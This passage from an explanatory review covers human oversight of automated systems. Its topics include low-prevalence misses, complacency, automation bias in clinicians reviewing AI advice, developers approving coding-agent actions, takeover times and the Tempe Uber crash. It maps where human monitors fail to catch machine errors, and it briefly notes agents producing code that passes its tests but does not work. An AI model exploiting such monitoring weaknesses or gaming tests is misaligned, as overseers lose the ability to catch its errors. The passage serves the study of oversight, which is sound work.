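Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Screening mammography in North America finds about three or four cancers in every 1,000 women. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a study session, where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the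 cancers during routine work than in the study session. The cases were identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap, but the study session also differed from routine work in other ways. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists similar findings for US airport security officers and for drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

Detection seems to keep falling as targets become rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found a logarithmic relationship between how often an item appeared and how often searchers detected it, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. Searchers detected the rarest items at extremely low rates. Experiments with a 1% error rate therefore probably don't show the worst case.

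The cause is partly the stricter threshold that signal detection theory predicts. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, hits and false alarms both fall when targets are rare, and people answer "nothing there" more quickly. But eye-tracking shows that searchers also look directly at fewer of the objects in each image. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a low *quitting threshold*, meaning that people give up the search sooner. It also reports that radiologists never looked directly at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed. Stopping early may be a sensible use of time, since most further looking would find nothing, but being more willing to raise an alarm won't help people find an object they didn't inspect.

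In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued for a less worrying explanation, that people who keep answering "nothing there" start to answer too fast. They found that misses fell readily when searchers could correct their last answer. On this view, many misses are slips of the hand that the searcher notices a moment too late. An undo button would be a simple remedy for those, but it wouldn't help with a cancer that the radiologist never looked at. Most later attempts to reduce the effect have had little success.

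*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of experiments that tested seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including slowing their responses and having two people search together. Detection improved only when participants were given bursts of searches in which targets were common and they received feedback. False alarms also rose, so the bursts probably made people more willing to report a target without making them much better at seeing one.

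### Complacency when the machine usually copes

Unlike the searchers in these experiments, a monitor has a machine to rely on and may check it less than its failure rate warrants, which is what *complacency* means here. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested for complacency in a simple flight simulation with 24 adults. Participants steered a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block had 16 gauge faults. The computer corrected most of them, and participants had ten seconds to notice and correct each of the others. The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel, but warned them that the computer was not fully reliable and that they had to supervise it.

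For half the participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected people to form a fixed opinion of a consistent machine and stop checking whether that opinion was right.

The group whose computer varied in reliability soon detected more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed, while the detection rate of the group whose computer had constant reliability stayed low. Both groups had been similarly good at the task when they did it by hand, and they steered and managed fuel equally well during the experiment, so the better monitors had not neglected their other work. When the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the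 other group.

The constant machine's level of reliability made no significant difference. People left to catch seven faults in ten minutes did no better than people left to catch two. If rarity alone made faults harder to catch, the people with seven should have done better, so this result supports the idea that predictability itself discourages checking. However, with only about six people at each constant level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability. Both levels were also far below what anyone would accept in a cockpit. The researchers warned that complacency might still limit performance after a total failure if the automation were 99% to 100% reliable.

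*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants in all. The difference in failure detection between constant and variable reliability became substantial after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to watch the gauges, the difference disappeared and they detected failures very efficiently under either pattern of reliability.

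This last result suggests that boredom is not the only reason people miss failures. In these sessions, people who only watched did well, while people who had other work missed failures. One explanation is that busy people have to choose where to look, and they favor a task that needs constant correction over a machine that seems dependable. But the gauges failed at least twice in ten minutes, often enough to keep a watcher interested. A plant operator who sees one failure a year lacks that stimulus, and the experiment does not show how well people watch for that long.

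Giving monitors an additional task does not necessarily involve them in the task they oversee. Steering the joystick kept participants active but gave them no information about the gauges.

### Controllers who control and controllers who watch

Air traffic control allows a cleaner comparison, because the same professional can direct aircraft or only watch them. In the 1990s, the Free Flight proposals would have made pilots, rather than controllers, responsible for keeping aircraft apart, leaving controllers largely to monitor. Metzger and Parasuraman's 2001 study tested the effect on safety most directly. Eighteen air traffic controllers worked in a simulation with moderate and heavy traffic, sometimes actively controlling the aircraft and sometimes passively monitoring them. The study measured how accurately and how early the controllers detected potential conflicts between aircraft, as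 well as their workload and their memory of where the aircraft were.

Controllers detected conflicts less well when they only monitored, and also when traffic was heavy. A plan that makes controllers monitors so that the system can handle more aircraft would create both conditions. Metzger and Parasuraman recommended that future designs leave authority over aircraft separation with the controller. Their participants were used to active control, and long practice as monitors might have narrowed the gap, but the finding comes from trained professionals doing a realistic version of their job.

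An earlier simulation suggests one reason for the difference. *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control* (1999) measured controllers' *situation awareness*, their grasp of what was happening in their airspace. After four 40-minute practice runs in an invented sector, the controllers worked four 30-minute scenarios. Their situation awareness was lower when they monitored traffic than when they controlled it, and it fell further as the task load rose. They also felt that monitoring was less work.

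They did not notice the loss of awareness and believed their awareness was the same in both roles. Monitors who are asked whether they are keeping up may therefore sincerely but wrongly say yes. A drop in reported workload can also look like an improvement when it partly reflects a weaker grasp of the traffic.

### Giving the task back for ten minutes

If doing the task keeps a person aware of it, doing it occasionally might be enough. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this with a similar flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel over three 30-minute sessions while the computer monitored the engine. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to the computer. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took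 it over. The control groups left the task to the computer throughout.

During the first 40 minutes of the experiment, every group was unlikely to notice the automation's failures. Two groups then had ten minutes of manual work, and both detected significantly more failures over the remaining 40 minutes. This worked even when only the weaker monitors did the manual work, so an organisation need not interrupt everyone.

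Switching between manual and automated control could itself hurt performance if people were clumsy whenever they resumed the task. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment, in which participants alternated between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes of automation on one of three tasks. The researchers found no lasting drop in performance when people returned to manual control. But each group had only six people, and ten minutes is too short a break for skills to fade.

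That experiment also measured how much people noticed while the computer was doing the task. The software occasionally made small errors, such as letting the steering target drift. Participants later reported 50% of these errors in steering, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. They missed the rest even though they had not done any of this work long enough to become bored with it.

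### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents that write software can now edit files and run commands, and they may ask the user for permission before an action. This formally gives the user oversight, but if nearly every request is safe, they face much the same problem as a baggage screener, who must spot rare threats among mostly harmless items. The user is also under pressure to approve requests, because every refusal delays their own work.

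For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise these agents. The developers configured agents before use, planned tasks with them, watched them work and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and had trouble reviewing the agents' code. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves a lot of reading, but it cannot catch code that passes its tests and still does not work, which agents also produce.

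Twelve of the developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and interviews cannot measure how many errors anyone missed. The participants were nonetheless experienced programmers, and most used agents every day. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people who know less about the technology to find the work harder.

A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading. Suppose that 1% of an agent's requests are harmful and that the user's sensitivity is again 2. A user who reads every request and maximises accuracy approves about 99.85% of them, including 90% of the harmful ones, while a user who clicks "approve" without reading approves 100%. Finding out whether approval prevents harm requires measuring the share of harmful requests that users refuse.

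Approving commands also calls for a lower threshold for refusal than accuracy alone would suggest. A user who wrongly refuses a command can usually allow it a minute later, but a wrongly approved one may permanently delete a database. Keeping the threshold low is difficult because the user notices the delay from a refusal immediately and almost never experiences a deletion.

Asking the user to review fewer requests could help. Suppose that fixed rules automatically approved 90% of the harmless requests and none of the harmful ones. Harmful requests would then make up about 9% of those that reach the user, and the same accuracy-maximising user would refuse 44% of the harmful requests they see instead of 10%. The gain depends on the rules being right, because no person would see a harmful request that the rules approved.

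## Judging an answer the machine has already given

Someone who reads every request from a software agent still has to judge whether each one is right. The reviewer looks for evidence about the case, compares it with the machine's answer, and decides whether to override that answer. Failing at any of these steps means catching fewer errors, but the remedy depends on the step. A radiologist who never looked beyond the highlighted regions of a scan needs a reason to look further, while one who saw a bleed but deferred to software that had missed it needs a better idea of when the software fails.

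*Automation bias* means giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. It leads people to follow wrong advice (an *error of commission*) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an *error of omission*).

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were. Out of 100 events,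 the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

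The aid increased the total number of correct responses, adding about 11 on the events it handled properly but leading to about six fewer on the other 12. The events it failed to announce were not hard to notice, since students without the aid missed almost none of them. Students with the aid missed two in five, even though they had the same gauges and map in front of them.

They underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. People can evidently rely too much on a machine even while underrating it, so telling them that it makes mistakes may not be enough to prevent overreliance.

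In a related experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, probably because trained people can question a wrong instruction but have nothing to question when an announcement is missing. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make either kind of error.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

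### Finding evidence that could reveal the error

A reviewer can check an answer diligently and still never test the part that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded how 36 people with at least basic Python skills checked a coding agent's work. Each person completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and had a *silent defect*, a mistake those tests did not detect, in the other two. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functionality.

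The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect, and traced how far each participant got.

| Stage reached | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, bringing the total to 28, a catch rate of 39%. Most of the failures came from what participants chose to check. In 23 tasks, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example did not necessarily reveal this, and even a sensible test with cancelled charges would have missed it. A test with a charge and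 an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants' confidence was little guide to whether they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

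Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their results. This is consistent with feedback helping, though practice may also have contributed.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. The overall catch rate is also specific to these defects, because the share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

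### Seeing the evidence without recognising the error

In five of the 35 tasks where a participant's own check exposed the defect, the participant did not realise what the result meant. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain this kind of lapse through attention. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because both involve giving too little attention to information that could contradict the machine. A person may not look at the information, or may look without taking it in. People also sometimes notice a contradiction and discount it in favour of the machine. A log showing that a reviewer opened a patient's file would rule out only a failure to look.

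Asking reviewers what they saw is also an unreliable check. When the pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

Checking a machine's answer against the evidence is hardest when the evidence is ambiguous. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* shows where this can happen. Physicians classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports, with and without an AI model. With the model's help, junior physicians made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. But 33 of their 800 readings changed from right to wrong, typically where the report was vague or the case fell between two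 categories. In such cases, a physician has little evidence for questioning a definite answer from the model.

### Deciding whether to override

Even trained professionals can defer to wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians.

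Assessors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the cases where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, each flawed recommendation lowered the score for its case by about 23 points.

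Both groups had access to the AI, so the trial cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI advice. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy below that baseline.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, found a much larger effect in mammography. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, and were shown suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct so that the product would seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

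| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, more experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The researchers simulated the AI, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how often a real product misleads them.

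Evidence from ordinary practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly diagnosed as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. But *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments. Their notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of physicians who worked without it. However, the notes being similar on average does not show how those physicians would have handled a wrong assessment.

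### When the machine gets worse

A reviewer may also have to notice when a previously reliable machine becomes unreliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. The participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its actual accuracy was 90%, 60%, 50% and 0% over successive sets of ten recordings. In the last set, the picture of the heart sound also failed to match the audio, which gave participants another clue to the malfunction.

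With the AI's advice, participants were 81% accurate in the first block, below the AI's own 90%. In the last block, where the AI was wrong every time, they were 58% accurate, meaning they caught 58% of its errors. In the three later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people who had not yet seen its advice. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system.

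It is tempting to conclude that the participants were careless, but a simple calculation suggests another explanation. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *a* on a yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the person is

*h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

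This is above one half only if *h* is greater than *a*. The table applies it to a person who is 80% accurate.

| Machine's accuracy | Chance that the person is right when they disagree | Expected disagreements in 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (the figure participants were told) | 14% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 31% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 73% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 80% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 100% | 8.0 |

A participant who believed the 96% figure had good reason to defer to the AI when they disagreed. Deferring became the wrong policy once the AI's accuracy had dropped to 60%, but nobody told participants which answers were correct, so the only sign of the change was about two more disagreements in every ten recordings. The experiment therefore partly measures the effect of an outdated accuracy claim. The outdated claim is a weaker excuse for deferring in the last block, where someone with this level of skill would have disagreed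 with the AI eight times out of ten.

Changes in participants' confidence support this reading. One group classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first answers held steady, but participants' confidence in them fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to question their own judgement instead of the machine's, though they describe this finding as exploratory.

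The experiment's steep decline in a fixed order was unlike most real malfunctions, which may be more subtle or come and go. Participants also had no patient in front of them and little other clinical information. In a hospital they would have had more evidence but less time to consider it.

### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician might also defer to a mistaken colleague or textbook. The experiments would then show a general effect of bad information rather than one specific to machines. The trial of AI-trained physicians can't be used to test this objection, because it compared sound and flawed advice from the same chatbot. A direct test would give people identical wrong advice and tell some of them that it came from a human expert.

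The objection is less convincing for errors of omission. In Skitka's experiment, the aid did not announce six of the events, and people who had it missed far more of those events than people without it. They may have taken the aid's silence to mean that nothing was wrong, but a person who had promised to call out every event could create the same expectation. The comparison shows that having an aid changed what people noticed, but not whether the aid had to be a machine.

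Wrong advice is a problem either way for an organisation that needs a high catch rate. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. If people are misled because they have too little independent evidence, better access to the evidence will help them more than lessons about the weaknesses of AI.

### Explanations and citations

Explanations are supposed to let the reviewer check the machine's reasoning, but the results so far are disappointing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that explanations did not fully prevent harm when clinicians received advice from a biased AI.

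Citations look more promising, because a reader can compare the answer with its source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations with 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

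The passages affected how physicians treated right and wrong advice alike:

| | Physician saw no supporting passage | Physician saw at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one of their own | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

A passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that an answer is correct. The physicians looked for evidence, as they were supposed to, but often missed this distinction. When they thought a passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

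These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive passages at random. Physicians may have found a passage more convincing on questions where they were already unsure. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show how much the citations contributed. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately.

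### Accuracy figures and warnings

A warning about a particular answer could help a reviewer decide which answers to check most carefully. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to work with or without such warnings. All diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light beside each recommendation. Each rating was the average of those given by three language models from different families.

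Physicians given the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The average does not show whether they rejected more bad advice, followed more good advice, or both. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together. The traffic light seems the likelier cause of the gain, since a single overall figure cannot show which recommendation is wrong. In the heart-sound study, an overall figure may even have made matters worse.

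The traffic light gives a second opinion from other AI models. It should work well on planted errors, which the other models are unlikely to share. ChatGPT's own errors might be harder to flag, because models tend to fail on the same questions, as Shi and colleagues found with Sonnet and Gemini. If the other models shared an error, it would get a green light and become even more convincing.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI helped most when its confidence was high and the radiologist's was low. Uncertain AI predictions made radiologists' performance worse, so labelling advice as uncertain may not make it harmless.

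Reviewers cannot safely rely on their own confidence to judge whether a machine's answer is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were 62.5% accurate when the AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to be more confident with the AI's support, but their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right.

### Answering before seeing the advice

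*Cognitive forcing* is a way of making people think about a case before they accept a machine's answer. One common version withholds the answer until the person has given their own. The person then has to look at the evidence, and has their own answer to compare with the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

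The heart-sound study compared this version with showing the AI's answer first, with 24 people in each group. Answering first did not improve performance overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, people who answered first were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. This difference deserves little weight because it is based on ten recordings per person, but nothing in the results suggests that answering first protected people from the AI's errors.

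The two studies measured different things. Cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance without improving accuracy if it also leads people to reject good advice. Its effect may also depend on the task. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the physician's own opinion.

The heart-sound results also suggest that cognitive forcing does too little to help people choose between their own answer and the AI's. Participants who answered first had already examined the evidence, and their initial accuracy did not decline, but they lost accuracy when they made that choice. The technique makes people look at the evidence and compare answers, but it gives them no information about which answer is more likely to be right. The physicians in the CORA study also answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48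 correct answers that differed from CORA's.

### Rejecting good advice

People also give machines too little weight. *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm performs better than the person, and it often develops after the person sees the algorithm make a mistake. This raises the wrongful override rate, and remedies that make people more suspicious of machines can raise it further.

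The CORA study is unusual in reporting enough detail to count both errors. The counts below follow from its published figures.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473, of which 467 right in the end | 48, of which 31 right in the end |
| Physician wrong at first | 171, of which 110 right in the end | 44, of which none right in the end |

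Physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right, a wrongful override rate of 10%. Their catch rate was 3.2 times their wrongful override rate, but because CORA was right 87.5% of the time, it would have had to be 7 times as high for them to match CORA's accuracy. Using CORA raised the physicians' accuracy by almost 12 percentage points but still left it about 5 points below CORA's own.

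Physicians lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. Their accuracy was 82.6%. It would have been 84.9% if they had kept every right answer that CORA contradicted, and 90.9% if they had switched from a wrong answer every time CORA offered the right one. No physician could do either perfectly, and abandoning a correct diagnosis may sometimes do more harm than keeping a wrong one. But a campaign against automation bias that made these physicians more sceptical of all CORA's advice could easily have lowered their accuracy.

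The study of 227 radiologists found the same problem on chest X-rays. By one common measure of accuracy, the AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy. The researchers attributed this to *automation neglect*, in which radiologists gave the AI's predictions less weight than they deserved. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. Neglect could explain that result, but so could physicians asking the model the wrong questions.

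People who overestimate their own accuracy will reject too much advice from any source, so neglect of a machine's advice need not come from a dislike of machines. Habit may matter too. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI identified every confirmed case of a severe narrowing of the heart's aortic valve. Cardiologists working alone had misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases in this selected group of patients. Their reporting changed little with the AI's help, particularly among the most experienced. Experience seems to have kept these cardiologists from using correct advice, though it gave radiologists in the mammography experiment some protection against wrong advice.

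## Taking over control and keeping the skill to do it

Someone who supervises a car or an aircraft has to take control while it is moving, whereas a reviewer who rejects a machine's answer can usually take a moment to find a better one. In a *takeover*, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what is happening, choose an action and carry it out before harm occurs.

### Losing track of the situation

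Air traffic controllers had less situation awareness when they only monitored traffic. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is relevant, comprehending it, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a driver perceives a figure with a bicycle at the edge of the road, comprehends that she is crossing, and projects that she will be in the car's lane in two seconds. Someone who looks up from a phone may reach the first level at a glance and still need time for the other two.

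People who leave a task to a machine have trouble keeping track of the machine and whatever it controls. Endsley calls this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. It makes a failure harder to detect and, once detected, harder to understand.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) used a navigation task in which an expert system, a program built on experts' rules, took over some or all of the decisions. When the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. Automation mainly affected the second level of situation awareness, so participants had perceived the facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively taking in the program's answers.

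### More automation, harder takeovers

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked a system as more automated if it took over a later stage of the task, such as deciding rather than analysing, or did more within a stage. The experiments measured very different things, so the researchers correlated rankings instead of raw scores, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1.

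| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation went with better performance in routine operation and worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over. The trade-off was greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that compared automation on either side of that line, the correlation (tau) between the degree of automation and performance was 0.68 in routine operation and −0.90 after a failure. In radiology, this is the difference between software that highlights a region of a scan and software that recommends what to do about it.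 The researchers suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay aware enough to continue without the machine. Where failures are a serious concern, they advised designers to leave people some part in deciding and acting.

More automation can be worth having even if it makes failures worse. Suppose the extra automation brings a benefit *G* each time it works and an additional loss *L* each time it fails, and fails on a share *f* of occasions. It is worth having as long as (1 − *f*)*G* > *fL*. If it fails once in 1,000 occasions, *L* has to be more than 999 times *G* before less automation is the better choice. *L* is easily that large for a plane crash but not for a misfiled document.

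The experiments give little information about the size of *L*, because rankings show only the direction of an effect. Most of the participants were also students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that such results predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. In a 2020 paper on simulated nuclear operations, they reported no such trade-off. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model and thinks designers can still use it if they simplify some parts and elaborate others. The disagreement is partly about expertise, since a trained operator with rich displays and colleagues nearby may keep track of a plant in ways that a student at a laboratory screen can't.

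### How long drivers need

Driving researchers have timed takeovers more often than anyone else. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers needed a little under three seconds on average to take over. They took longer when holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration instead of only on a screen.

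At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 50 metres in that time. Researchers usually stop timing at the driver's first steering or braking movement, which may come before the driver understands the situation, so a quick response can be wrong. Participants in these studies also tend to know that a takeover is coming.

The figures apply best to cars that ask the driver to take over. With *partial automation*, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout because the car may fail without asking for help. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies of such systems found that drivers looked away from the road much more often, while others did not.

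### Tempe: a warning that came too late

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat while the automated system drove. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she had been operating the vehicle for about 19 minutes, and the road was dry and lit by street lights.

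According to Smart Cities Dive, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Each change reset its record of her movement, according to the article *Blind Spot*, so the system did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically. The car instead began to slow gradually, and alerted the operator about a second later.

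That left her roughly 0.2 seconds, far less than the average takeover time in the driving experiments, so the alert came too late to help any operator. She could have seen Herzberg earlier through the windscreen, but she was watching a video on a mobile device, Fortune (2019) reported. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

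Uber had made that failure more likely and more dangerous. Its developers relied on the operator to catch what the software missed, and Volvo's own emergency braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. According to Fortune, Uber had cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one less than five months before the crash. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

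### Air France 447: a warning without understanding

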